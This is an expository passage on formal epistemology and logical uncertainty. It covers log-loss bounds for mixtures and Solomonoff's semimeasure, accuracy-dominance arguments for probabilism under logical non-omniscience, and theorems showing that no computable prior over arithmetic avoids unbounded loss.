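Sterkenburg emphasises that the bound does not assume that any component is true or that the answers come from a random process. But it limits only the total excess. All 10 bits could come from one sentence to which the calculator gave probability 1 and the mixture gave 1/1024. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the constant is 1,000 bits, so the mixture could do no better than guessing on the first thousand sentences and still satisfy the bound.

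The bound also doesn't account for computing time. To find the mixture's probability for the 10^100th digit, a reasoner would have to run the calculator up to that digit. A mixture can therefore make good use of a program's predictions only if the reasoner has enough computing time to run the program.

### Solomonoff's universal semimeasure

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using a mixture of this kind to predict any sequence of 0s and 1s. Such a sequence can record the answers to any list of yes-or-no questions. Ideally, the mixture would contain every computable prior over sequences, but no program can list all of those priors and nothing else.

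Leonid Levin avoided this problem by enlarging the class. A semimeasure is a function m that gives each finite string of 0s and 1s a number, such that the empty string gets at most 1 and m(x0) + m(x1) ≤ m(x) for every string x. For an ordinary probability distribution both are equalities, but a semimeasure's values over all strings of a given length can add up to less than 1. Levin included every semimeasure whose values a program can approach from below, even if the program never shows how close it has come. A program can list the members of this class, and a mixture of all of them is also in the class.

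The usual construction feeds a sequence of fair coin tosses into a universal computer, one that can run any program. The universal semimeasure of a string is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. Some runs stop producing output after a few symbols, so the probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions can sum to less than the probability of the string itself. If a component of the mixture has a code of k bits, the coin tosses produce that code with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the component has at least that weight. The log loss of the universal semimeasure therefore exceeds that of a component with a 10-bit code by at most 10 bits.

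The universal semimeasure is a weighted mixture that includes every computable prior, so it dominates all of them. Its total log loss on all the digit sentences of π is at most the length in bits of the code for a program that computes the answers. This makes it the standard example of a prior that learns any computable pattern.

The semimeasure m has two serious weaknesses. No program can compute it, and its predictions are even harder to approximate than m itself. The predicted probability that 1 comes after x is m(x1)/m(x). A program can approximate m(x1) and m(x) from below, but at any stage its estimate of their ratio may be too high or too low. Sterkenburg thinks this refutes the claim that Solomonoff found a universal method of prediction.

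The semimeasure also depends on the choice of universal computer. Any two universal computers can simulate each other, so their semimeasures dominate each other up to a constant factor, but that factor can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg proves that for every universal computer there is another such that, on some sequence, the predictions from the two never converge to each other.

### Why the bound depends on log loss

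The argument for the bound works because total log loss depends only on the joint probability of all the answers. Other losses, such as Brier loss, also depend on how the prior divides that probability between the steps. Suppose two sentences are both true. One prior gives the first sentence probability 1/2 and, after learning that it is true, gives the second 1/2. Another prior gives them 1/4 and 1. Both priors give the pair of answers a joint probability of 1/4, so both lose 2 bits, but their total Brier losses are 0.5 and 0.5625.

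A mixture's total Brier loss can exceed that of one of its components by an amount that grows without limit. This happens in the earlier example of a long list in which 28% of the sentences are true, if the true ones are evenly spread. The equal mixture of A and B dominates A with c = 1/2. But conditioning shifts weight towards B, which has the lower log loss, so the mixture's probabilities gradually approach B's. Because A has the lower Brier loss, the mixture's Brier loss is then about 0.016 higher than A's per sentence for as long as the list continues.

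The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk found a method that restores a constant bound for some losses, including Brier loss. It reweights the components according to their past performance on the chosen loss and combines their predictions by a rule other than simple averaging. However, the result is no longer an ordinary prior that the reasoner updates by conditioning.

Even for log loss, the bound applies to the joint probability of the answers, not to the sum of the losses on separate sentences. If a reasoner uses the mixture of A with the π calculator to assign probabilities to a million sentences about digits of π, without learning any answers in between, the calculator's weight stays at 1/1024. The mixture then gives each false sentence a probability of about 0.1, as A does, and loses about 0.15 bits on it, so the losses add up to far more than 10 bits.

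## What accuracy requires of a reasoner who does not know all of logic

One prior accuracy-dominates another if it has a lower loss in every admitted world. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used accuracy dominance to argue that rational people obey the probability axioms. *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic* (Dethier 2021) presents a version of the argument with two premises and a conclusion. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a sentence.

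1. A person is rational only if no rival credences accuracy-dominate theirs.
2. Some rival dominates a person's credences if and only if those credences break the probability axioms.
3. So a person is rational only if their credences obey the probability axioms.

Suppose someone gives credence 0.6 to a sentence S and also 0.6 to its negation. If S is true, their Brier loss is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If S is false, the loss is also 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.50 either way, so they dominate the original credences.

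A diagram with the credence in S on one axis and the credence in not-S on the other shows why this works. The world where S is true is the point (1, 0), the world where S is false is (0, 1), and Brier loss is the squared distance from the credences to the point for the true world. The credences that obey the axioms lie on the line between the two worlds. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The segment joining these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the Brier loss of (0.6, 0.6) is 0.02 greater than that of (0.5, 0.5) in both worlds.

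With more sentences and more worlds, the line becomes a solid region of all the weighted averages of the worlds. Credences outside the region are farther from every world than the nearest point in the region is. For credences inside the region, no rival has a lower loss in every world. These credences are a weighted average of the worlds, and because Brier loss is strictly proper, they have the lowest average loss under those weights. A rival with a lower loss in every world would have a lower average too, which is impossible. Bruno de Finetti proved this for Brier loss in 1974. Predd and colleagues extended it in 2009 to a wide class of strictly proper losses, as Kelley (2020) recounts in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*.

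The geometry works for any set of worlds. It yields the probability axioms only if the worlds obey classical logic.

### One credence, two sets of worlds

Suppose a reasoner gives credence 0.1 to D, the sentence that the 10^100th digit of π is 7. If only worlds consistent with PA count, D has the same truth value in all of them. The reasoner's credence is therefore dominated, since credence 0 has a lower loss in every world if D is false, and credence 1 does if D is true.

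If the reasoner also admits worlds with the other answer, nothing dominates 0.1, 0.9 or any other credence in D, so the argument no longer rules any of them out.

The first verdict is also hard to act on. The reasoner can work out that a credence of either 0 or 1 dominates 0.1, but not which one does. Calculated from the reasoner's own credence of 0.1, moving to 0 would raise the expected Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.1.

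### Pettigrew's change of worlds

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2021 that the standard arguments seem to require logical omniscience only because they compare credences across the wrong worlds. Joyce's argument and the Dutch book argument both start from a list of worlds, and the bets in a Dutch book must lose money in every world on the list.

If the list of possible worlds contained only the actual world, everyone with a less than perfectly accurate credence would be irrational, which confuses being rational with being right. A list of every world that is possible given the identities of things has a similar problem. Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so no such world contains one man without the other, and someone who had never heard of the name change would be irrational to doubt that they were the same person. Pettigrew thinks that in both cases a better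 option exists but the person has no way of seeing it, and that the same is true if the list contains only the logically possible worlds. A student who has just learned truth tables is not irrational to be unsure of a complicated tautology before filling in the table.

Pettigrew uses the worlds that the person has not ruled out. This is Hacking's idea of personal possibility with one change, which is that any of the person's perceiving, remembering or reasoning can rule out a world, even if it does not amount to knowledge. The geometry then gives a norm he calls Personal Probabilism, under which a person's credences should be a weighted average of the truth values in their personally possible worlds.

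The norm requires more of a person as they reason. Let A be the sentence that the remote digit of π is 7, B that it is 8, and C that the digit d satisfies d² − 15d + 56 = 0. Someone who has not considered how these sentences are related has eight personally possible worlds, one for each combination of truth values, and the norm allows any credences. Solving the equation shows that C is true exactly when A or B is. This leaves four worlds, and the credence in C must now be at least as high as each of the credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. Noticing that a digit cannot be both 7 and 8 removes another world, and the credence in C must then equal the sum.

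Suppose the person still has credences of 0.1 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.05 in C. The nearest permitted credences are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, and their Brier loss is lower by 0.0075 in each of the three remaining worlds. But a sensible person would keep A and B at 0.1 and raise C to 0.2. These new credences don't dominate the old ones, because their loss is higher if the digit is neither 7 nor 8. Dominance therefore shows that the three original credences don't fit together, but it doesn't show which of them to change.

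### Learning by striking out worlds

Pettigrew distinguishes two ways of learning. In the first, people learn a sentence that they already had a credence in, and they should condition on it. In the second, learning only removes worlds. Solving the equation in the example is learning of the second kind, because the person had no credence in any sentence saying that C is equivalent to "A or B".

For such cases Pettigrew proposes a rule called superconditioning. It requires that some set of weights on the worlds reproduces the person's old credences, and that the person plans, for each possible result, to delete the worlds it excludes and scale up the weights of the rest. If the plan breaks this rule, some other combination of old credences and plan has a lower total loss, adding the loss before learning to the loss after, in every personally possible world.

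The rule is permissive, because many different weights can reproduce the same credences. Suppose the person knows that A and B can't both be true, gives each 0.1, and gives C 0.5 because they haven't looked at the equation. If the weights make C independent of the digit, solving the equation leaves A and B at 0.1 and lowers C to 0.2. If C is true in every world with a 7 or an 8, A and B rise to 1/7 and C falls to 2/7. If C is false in every such world, all three fall to 0. The person could plan for any of these results without violating the norm.

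### Is it rational not to bother?

Under Personal Probabilism, someone who never reasons never rules anything out on logical grounds and so escapes most of the constraints. Pettigrew answers this worry with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which Hacking had also used. People never expect to do worse by receiving free information and conditioning on it before they make a decision, and they expect to do better if it might change their choice. Getting logical information takes time and effort, so people should reason when the expected gain outweighs them.

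Someone offered $10 for correctly naming a digit of π, who thinks all ten digits equally likely, expects to win $1 by guessing and $10 by calculating, so the calculation is worth up to $9. It is irrational to guess the 100th digit, which a computer can calculate in an instant, but rational to guess the 10^100th, which is far harder to calculate. Whether a derivation is worth doing also depends on the person, since the same derivation takes a logic teacher less effort than a beginner. A reasoner with free and unlimited computing should know all of logic, but it need not know every empirical fact, because observation would still take effort.

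This is a better answer than Hacking's bookmaker, but it relies on the person's own estimate of the gain from checking. Someone who is certain, for no good reason, that a digit is 3 expects to gain nothing by checking.

A deeper problem is that people can rule out every world where a sentence is false, a few at a time, without noticing that none are left. Pettigrew claims that a person always notices when a sentence has become true in all of their remaining worlds, because they must have ruled out every world where it is false. Without this claim, his norm could require certainty in something the person doesn't realise. In the colouring problem, F says that some red and blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 meets every condition on the triples. For each triple, a mathematician in 2015 who understood F could rule out all the worlds in which F is true and that triple has a single colour.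 Every colouring breaks at least one condition, so together these steps remove every world in which F is true. The norm then requires certainty that F is false, which nobody had before 2016.

Pettigrew could reply that understanding a condition doesn't rule out every world that violates it. But then learning a sentence would not rule out every world in which it is false, and conditioning assumes that it does. He leaves open how reasoning rules out worlds, and the difficulty of the original problem now lies in that question.

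### Dethier's objection

Dethier raises a different objection to the standard argument. The argument's mathematics requires every world to be classically consistent, yet its appeal is that it seems to need only one value, closeness to the truth. When all worlds are consistent, the only permitted credence in "A and not-A" is 0. Adding a single world in which that sentence is true permits any credence between 0 and 1. Dethier asks whether a concern for truth can justify excluding such worlds.

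Dethier thinks we can't dismiss accuracy in impossible worlds just because those worlds are not candidates for the truth, since the same argument would require certainty about facts that people can only learn by observation. Many philosophers hold that "all whales are mammals" is true in every possible world, although people had to examine whales to discover it. If accuracy matters only in possible worlds, credence 1 in this sentence dominates every lower credence, and people with no evidence about whales must be certain of it. They would have to believe it while also believing that their evidence doesn't support it, which most epistemologists regard as clearly irrational.

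Applied to mathematics, the same reasoning has a stronger consequence than the one Dethier draws. If arithmetical truths are necessary, as philosophers usually suppose, only one assignment of truth values to arithmetical sentences could be correct. A concern for truth alone would then require credence 1 in Goldbach's conjecture if it is true and 0 if it is false, even if PA can neither prove nor refute it. This requirement is far stricter than coherence with respect to PA.

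Dethier considers several replies. One is to deny that there is any necessity beyond logic and the meanings of words, so that "all whales are mammals" is no longer a problem. Dethier calls this a worrying amount of metaphysics to take on for a thesis about credences. It also wouldn't help with arithmetic unless arithmetical truths were either not necessary or all truths of logic. Another reply is to accept that only the actual world counts. This is consistent, but then "rational" means "omniscient" and no longer describes a way of doing well with limited information.

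The remaining reply adds the principle that a person's evidence, even if they have learned nothing, rules out exactly the worlds that are classically inconsistent with it. This makes the argument valid again. But the principle already requires everyone to rule out logically impossible worlds, so it assumes the demand for logical omniscience that the argument was meant to support. Dethier doubts the principle because he thinks it can be rational to give some contradictions positive credence, although he doesn't argue for that here.

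Dethier's objection is not aimed at Personal Probabilism, which openly chooses its worlds by what the person has ruled out. But he says that any such choice changes what "accuracy" measures, since some of the worlds could never have been the truth. Pettigrew reasonably answers that the measure tracks how well people are doing by their own lights. A defender of the classical axioms can't give that answer, because everyone may be unsure of a tautology that is too complicated for anyone to recognise. Dethier's objection therefore seems correct against the original argument. Accuracy can show what follows from a choice of worlds, but it can't justify leaving out the worlds in which the digit of π is wrong.

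### Measuring how incoherent a reasoner is

Another response is to keep the classical standard, admit that anyone who is unsure about mathematics falls short of it, and ask by how much. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, develop this idea with bets. A bookie posts prices that match their credences, and a gambler chooses which bets to buy or sell and at what stakes. If the prices are incoherent, the gambler can guarantee a profit. Because doubling every stake doubles this profit, they divide it by the total amount that the bookie could lose on the bets taken one at a time. They define the bookie's rate of loss as the highest ratio the gambler can guarantee.

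A bookie with credences of 0.6 in both S and not-S will pay 60 cents for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins. Exactly one bet wins, so the bookie pays $1.20 and gets back $1. The certain loss of 20 cents is one sixth of the $1.20 at risk, and this fraction is the rate of loss. In general, if exactly one of n sentences is true and the credences in them add up to q > 1, the rate of loss is (q − 1)/q. If they add up to r < 1, the rate is (1 − r)/(n − r). Rounding three credences of one third to 0.33 gives a rate of about 0.005, and rounding them to ten decimal places instead makes the rate about a hundred million times smaller.

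This index doesn't suit single mathematical sentences. If D is false, a bookie who pays anything for a bet on D loses all of it, so the rate is 1 whether the credence is 0.9 or 0.001. For such cases Seidenfeld and colleagues divide by the stake instead, which makes the degree of incoherence of a single credence in a mathematical sentence equal to the difference between the credence and the truth value. That is a sensible measure of error, but the reasoner can't calculate it without knowing whether D is true.

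They also show that an incoherent reasoner can still learn by Bayes' rule. A random point in a circle lands in an inscribed square with probability 2/π. A reasoner who can't calculate 2/π starts with a uniform distribution over its possible values. This distribution is incoherent because 2/π is a constant. The reasoner then updates on whether each random point lands in the square. With probability 1, the distribution concentrates on 2/π and its degree of incoherence falls to zero. In their example, after 10^16 points the reasoner is more than 99.9% sure that the sixth decimal of π is 2.

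Anyone can calculate six decimals with far less work. The number of points needed grows about a hundredfold with each further decimal, so this method is hopeless for the 10^100th digit. The example shows that incoherence need not prevent learning, but the learning here depends on a stream of data whose frequencies reveal the answer.

### Does becoming more coherent make a reasoner more accurate?

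A reasoner who cannot be fully coherent may still benefit from becoming more coherent. Kelley mentions work by Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel on accuracy dominance for reasoners who only approximate coherence. Under Brier loss, whether moving closer to coherence improves accuracy depends on the direction in which the reasoner's credences move.

| Credences in S and not-S | Rate of loss | Brier loss if S is true | Brier loss if S is false |
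|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 1/11 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 1/11 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Moving from the credences in the first row straight towards the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy in both worlds, even if the reasoner stops halfway. In general, if the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences is s, going a fraction t of the way lowers the Brier loss in every world by at least (2t − t²)s. Going halfway therefore lowers the loss by at least 3s/4, which is three quarters of the reduction guaranteed by going all the way.

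The last two rows also reduce incoherence, but they do so by favouring one truth value for S, and the loss rises sharply if S is true. A lower rate of loss therefore does not guarantee greater accuracy. To move straight towards the nearest coherent point, a reasoner must also know which combinations of truth values are possible. That is easy for a sentence and its negation, but for D on its own, the nearest point that is coherent with respect to PA is the answer to the calculation.

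### Infinitely many sentences

A prior over the language of arithmetic covers infinitely many sentences, so its total loss may be infinite. Someone who gives each sentence "the nth digit of π is 7" a credence of 0.1 has a Brier loss of at least 0.01 on every one of them, and therefore an infinite total loss in every world. Someone who is certain that no digit of π is 7 has a total loss of zero in a world without any 7s. The second person's total loss is thus never higher than the first's and sometimes lower, a relation called weak dominance, even though everyone knows that π contains 7s. In any world with infinitely many 7s, both totals are infinite, so total loss cannot be used to rank the two people's credences there.

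Kelley gives an example of full dominance, in which the loss is strictly lower in every world. It can be put in terms of Fermat primes, which are primes of the form 2^(2^k) + 1. Mathematicians know of five. Suppose a reasoner is sure that there are only finitely many and gives credence 1/√(N + 1) to the sentence that there are at least N, for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These credences are coherent, but their squares (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) add up to infinity, so the total loss is infinite in every world. Someone who is certain that there are exactly five has a loss of 1 for each prime by which they are wrong. This loss is always finite, so their credences dominate the first reasoner's.

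So coherence no longer protects a reasoner from dominance, but incoherence is still a defect. Kelley proves that for any incoherent credences over countably many sentences, there are coherent credences that at least weakly dominate them, and that are strictly more accurate in every world if the incoherent credences have finite loss in every world. Her theorem covers Brier loss and similar bounded losses, but not log loss.

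One way to restore the full result is to give later sentences less weight. In an unpublished theorem that Kelley discusses, James Walsh multiplies the Brier loss on the ith sentence by 2⁻ⁱ, so the total never exceeds 1. Every incoherent set of credences is then dominated by a coherent set, and no coherent set is even weakly dominated. But the sentences after the tenth have a combined weight of 1/1024, so a reasoner could be as wrong as possible about all of them and lose less than 0.001. The weights and the order of the sentences don't affect which credences avoid dominance, but they can change which of two coherent priors scores better.

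Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, reviews limits on other conditions one might place on the loss. Alexander Pruss proved that no real-valued loss is strictly proper for a reasoner with a credence in every set of worlds, if there are uncountably many such sets. There are more coherent priors than ways of assigning losses to worlds, so two different priors must have the same loss in every world, which strict propriety forbids. This does not rule out a strictly proper loss for the sentences of arithmetic, because there are only countably many of them. Kelley and Sven Neth found a problem that arises even for countable collections of propositions. Suppose that the weights on every infinite selection of propositions add up to infinity, as equal weights do. If the reasoner also has a credence in every finite set of worlds, then all credences except perfectly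 accurate ones are weakly dominated.

Michael Nielsen avoids these results by placing weaker requirements on a loss than strict propriety and additivity. Kelley worries that some of the losses he then allows may not be genuine measures of inaccuracy. She proposes judging credences only in contexts where accuracy is well defined, each limited to the propositions relevant to some question. She counts credences as irrational if a rival dominates them in at least one such context and there are alternatives that are dominated in none. Finite contexts are enough for the probability axioms, because any incoherent set of credences is incoherent on some finite list of sentences. The person with credence 0.6 in both S and its negation is less accurate than they could be about those two sentences, whatever they think about infinitely many others.

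## What no computable prior can achieve

A prior over all the sentences of arithmetic has infinitely many values, so a reasoner can't store them all in a table and has to work out each one when it is needed. A program can presumably work out anything a real reasoner can. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* builds a theory of rationality on the limits of what programs can compute, ignoring time, memory and noise. If no program can meet a requirement even under these generous assumptions, no real reasoner can either, and Lopez-Wild concludes that real reasoners are not obliged to meet it.

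*At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, which Lopez-Wild wrote with two coauthors, applies this test to priors over arithmetic. It starts from a demanding set of axioms and weakens them in search of a computable prior.

### The Gaifman condition

Let F be a property of numbers. The Gaifman condition, which Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, ties the probability of "some x has F" to the probabilities of its instances:

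P(some x has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)).

Suppose F(x) means that x is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Then the probability that Goldbach's conjecture is false must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number up to n is a counterexample.

In *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982), every world contains the standard numbers and nothing else. Worlds differ only in how they interpret some added empirical vocabulary, such as a predicate for the tosses that land heads. Mercier and colleagues argue that the Gaifman condition follows from this choice of worlds, but the argument also needs the prior to be countably additive. Every object in these worlds is named by a numeral, so "some x has F" is true exactly when F(0) is true, or F(1), and so on. Countable additivity then makes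 the probability of "some x has F" the limit of the probabilities of "F(0) or ... or F(n)" as n grows. The addition law doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only finitely many sentences at a time. A prior over these worlds can obey that law and still violate the Gaifman condition by giving probability 1 to some toss landing heads and probability 0 to heads on each particular toss.

The choice of worlds is natural for a scientist who will only ever encounter a countable sequence of things. "All swans are white" then means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on.

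### Why the condition leaves only the truth

Mercier and colleagues next admit every world that obeys PA, but keep the Gaifman condition as an axiom. They prove that any prior that is coherent with respect to PA and meets the condition gives probability 1 to every arithmetical sentence that is true of the standard numbers and 0 to every one that is false. (The preprint misprints the addition law in this theorem, with a product of two probabilities where it means their sum.)

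The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers ("every" and "some"). Any sentence is provably equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so it is enough to consider sentences of that form.

- A sentence with no quantifiers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, comes down to a calculation. PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so its probability is 1 or 0 accordingly.
- Suppose the result holds for sentences with k quantifiers, and "some x has F" has k + 1. Each instance F(n) has k quantifiers, so its probability is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If F(m) is true for some m, every disjunction that includes F(m) has probability 1, and so does the limit. If every instance is false, each finite disjunction has probability 0, since its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of its parts. The limit is then 0.
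- "Every x has F" is the negation of "some x lacks F", so its probability is 1 minus that of a sentence the previous step has already covered.

Such a prior leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. It must give Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 if the conjecture is true, even if PA cannot prove it. It must also give probability 1 to the consistency of PA, because PA proves of each number separately that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

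This prior is undefinable in arithmetic as well as uncomputable. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out the codes of exactly the true sentences. If a formula True(x) did so, the kind of self-reference that produced the program Contrary would also produce a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of the code of L", and L would be true if and only if it was not. If a formula of arithmetic defined the prior, "the prior gives x probability 1" would pick out those codes, so no formula can define it. A program with access to an oracle for the halting problem (the question of which programs eventually stop) therefore could not compute the prior either, nor could one with an oracle for the halting problem of those programs, and so on for any finite number of steps.

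Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed a way around it. They count a prior as definable if arithmetic can define its values on elementary empirical sentences, since those values determine the rest of the prior. These sentences combine statements like "toss 7 lands heads" using words such as "and" and "not". Mercier and colleagues object that the only arithmetic in these sentences is the names of numbers, so the definition covers none of the sentences that people wanted a rich language to express. One could extend the definition to arithmetical sentences up to some fixed complexity, but then the computable priors would cover only sentences in which every quantifier has a bound, as in "some x below 1,000".

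### Keeping only the simplest part

A more modest hope is to keep the condition only for simple generalisations. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a reasoner who checks more and more even numbers might be expected to approach certainty that it is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) announces a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski. Suppose a program's probabilities meet some plausible coherence requirements and converge to 1 on every true sentence of the form "every x has F", where a calculation can check F for each x. Then in the limit they are arbitrarily low on some true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that G(x, y)". The twin prime conjecture has this second form, since it states that for every x there is a pair of twin primes above x.

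The proof is short if the limiting prior is coherent with respect to PA. If a sentence of the second form is false, then for some number m, "every y fails to satisfy G(m, y)" is a true sentence of the first form. That sentence has probability 1, so the false sentence, which contradicts it, has probability 0. If every true sentence of the second form had probability at least 1/100, a program could compute successive estimates of a sentence's probability and guess "true" whenever the current estimate was above 1/200. It would change its guess only finitely many times and end with the right answer. No program can do this for every sentence of the second form, because "program p halts on every input" has that form, and logicians have proved that programs cannot settle such sentences even in the limit. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 1/100.

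So a reasoner that comes to accept every true statement with the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture must become nearly certain that some true statements with the form of the twin prime conjecture are false.

### Completing PA one sentence at a time

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the Gaifman condition and require only coherence with respect to PA. This lets the prior assign probability to worlds with extra elements, where "some x has F" can be true even though F(n) is false for every natural number n.

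Their first example of such a prior has a single world. The construction starts with the theorems of PA and goes through a list of all the sentences, adding each one unless PA and the sentences already added refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a complete and consistent extension of PA. The prior gives probability 1 to the sentences in this extension and 0 to the rest.

This prior is limit-computable. A program can provisionally accept every sentence and search for refutations. When it finds one, it rejects the refuted sentence and reconsiders its decisions about later sentences. The first ten decisions can change at most 1,023 times in all (2¹⁰ − 1), but the program has no general way to determine whether another change is coming.

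The prior is coherent, but it can be badly wrong. If the list begins with "PA is inconsistent", the construction accepts that sentence, because PA cannot refute it. Conditioning also never changes the prior's probabilities, because they are all 0 or 1. To make learning possible, Mercier and colleagues start the construction from PA plus different empirical statements and take a weighted average of the resulting priors. For example, one completion might start with "the first toss lands heads" and another with "the first toss lands tails", each with weight one half. Observing the toss then changes some probabilities. But a mixture of m completions has at most m worlds, and each world fixes the outcome of every toss and the truth value of every arithmetical sentence. In the example, observing the first toss therefore makes the reasoner certain of everything else.

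### Why no program can do better

A program that computed a prior coherent with PA could separate PA's theorems from the sentences it refutes, so such a prior can at best be limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues show this by supposing that a program computes such a prior P and using it to build a completion of PA. The procedure keeps a list of accepted sentences whose conjunction has positive probability. For each new sentence A, it calculates P(list and A) and P(list and not-A) more and more precisely until one of them is clearly above 0, then adds A or not-A accordingly. The search always ends because the two probabilities add up to P(list), which is positive.

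A coherent prior gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. Every finite part of the growing list has positive probability, so it is consistent with PA. The procedure therefore decides membership in a complete, consistent extension of PA. It would answer yes to every theorem of PA and no to every refutable sentence, which is impossible because these two sets are recursively inseparable.

The same limits apply if a program need only approximate the prior's values from below, as programs can for the universal semimeasure. P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, so a lower bound on P(not-A) gives an upper bound on P(A). The program can therefore compute each value to any desired precision by tightening both bounds.

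### Unbounded log loss on the theorems

A weaker option is a prior that respects truth tables but not PA, and some such priors are computable. For example, a prior can treat each unit as an independent fair coin toss, so that the probability of a sentence is the fraction of rows in its truth table that make it true. A reasoner with such a prior could hope to make up for its initial ignorance by conditioning on theorems as it proves them.

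In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski reports a result that limits this hope. Suppose a program lists all the theorems of PA as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and a reasoner with prior P learns each theorem before considering the next. The reasoner's total log loss after n theorems is −log P(T₁ and ... and Tₙ). If P is computable and propositionally coherent, this total eventually exceeds any bound.

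The probability of T₁ and ... and Tₙ cannot increase as n grows, so it approaches some limit c. If c is 0, the loss is unbounded. The remaining case is that c is above 0.

1. For some n, the conjunction of the first n theorems has a probability below 4c/3. Call this conjunction F.
2. Let T be any theorem. A long enough conjunction from the list contains both F and T, and its probability is at least c. So P(F and T) is at least c, and the probability of T given F is at least c/P(F), which is above 3/4.
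3. If A is refutable, not-A is a theorem, so the probability of A given F is below 1/4.
4. A program can compute the probability of any sentence given F to within one quarter, and answer yes if the result is above one half. This program answers yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence. No such program exists, so c must be 0.

Nobody needs to be able to find c or F for this argument to work, since the contradiction only requires that they exist. The order of the theorems doesn't matter either, because every order gives the same limit c. (It matters a great deal for what happens to the probabilities of other sentences along the way.)

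Propositional coherence is essential, because without it a reasoner could give every sentence probability 1 and have no loss on the theorems. The loss comes from what follows from PA's axioms by the logic of "every" and "some", not from the axioms themselves. If each axiom is written so that it begins with "every", truth tables treat them all as separate units, and a computable prior can give all of them probability 1 together.

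Since c is also the total weight of the worlds that obey PA, the theorem means that a computable prior over propositionally consistent worlds gives the ones that obey PA a total weight of zero. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, credit Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare with a stronger version: even a program that tosses coins and may sometimes run forever has probability 0 of producing a complete and consistent extension of PA. This version also covers Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, which therefore has unbounded loss even though it dominates every computable prior.

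### Where the losses come from

One can also prove the result by building sentences that a given prior P will get wrong. Consider a new version of the program Contrary, which takes inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Cₙ be the sentence "Contrary outputs 1 on input n". On input n, Contrary computes its own earlier outputs, finds which answer to Cₙ is more likely under P conditioned on those outputs, and then makes the other answer true. PA proves the right answer each time, but P conditioned on the earlier outputs gave it a probability of at most about one half, and so loses at least about 1 bit on each sentence. (These bounds are approximate because a program can only approximate P, but the resulting errors can be kept below 1 bit in total.) After 20 inputs, the conjunction of the right answers is a theorem to which P gave a probability of at most about one in a million.

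The reasoner would do just as well on these sentences by giving each a probability of one half. Like log loss, total Brier loss grows without limit, by about 0.25 or more per sentence. Another reasoner could predict Contrary perfectly by running it, but that reasoner's prior would fail in the same way on a version of Contrary built against it.

Bienvenu and Porter use a similar strategy against all computable priors at once, in a proof they trace to Leonid Levin and Frank Stephan. For each k, they reserve 2^(k+1) questions about the outputs of a program. The program waits until the universal semimeasure gives a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ to the combinations of answers that are still possible. It then answers another question in whichever way rules out at least half of that weight. Each answer removes at least 2^(−k−1) from a total weight of at most 1, so the program never runs out of questions.

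It follows that there is a computable function f such that the semimeasure gives a total weight of at most 2⁻ᵏ to all the PA-consistent ways of answering the first f(k) sentences of arithmetic. A prior with a program of b bits has a weight of at least 2⁻ᵇ in the semimeasure, so it gives those answers a total probability of at most 2^(b−k). Its log loss on the theorems that rule out the other answers is therefore at least k − b bits. Storing known theorems in the program could improve the prior, but each extra bit of program lowers this bound by only one bit.

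### What remains possible

A prior's total loss can grow without limit while its average loss per theorem falls towards zero, if the sentences it predicts badly are rare enough among the theorems on a list. None of these results rules out a computable prior that does well on most of the mathematics people care about.

Some classes of sentences also allow bounded loss. If one program can decide every sentence in a class, a computable prior can give the true ones probability 1 and treat all other units as coin tosses, but only by calculating the answers. This works for the digits of π and for all sentences about the natural numbers that use addition but not multiplication, for which Mojżesz Presburger published a decision procedure in 1929.

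Any computable assignment of probabilities to sentences, even one that meets only a weaker coherence requirement or none, gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.6 on infinitely many of the sentences that PA decides. If there were only finitely many such exceptions, a program could store their right answers in a table, use the assignment for the rest, and so separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. The assignment's total loss, summed over individual sentences, is therefore infinite under both Brier loss and log loss.

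At the end of their preprint, Mercier and colleagues call for a computable prior that "learns *logically*", and propose looking at impossible worlds. Such a prior would only have to give B probability 1 after conditioning on both A and "if A then B", and could give theorems of PA probabilities below 1. A computable prior can easily meet this requirement, since every propositionally coherent prior does when the statements it is conditioned on have positive joint probability. But meeting it doesn't make the prior accurate, and no fixed prior of this kind can avoid the infinite total loss. Their other suggestion is to move to a richer language such as second-order arithmetic, which also has variables for sets of numbers and can express much more of the mathematics used in science. They expect this to make an interesting computable prior even harder to find.

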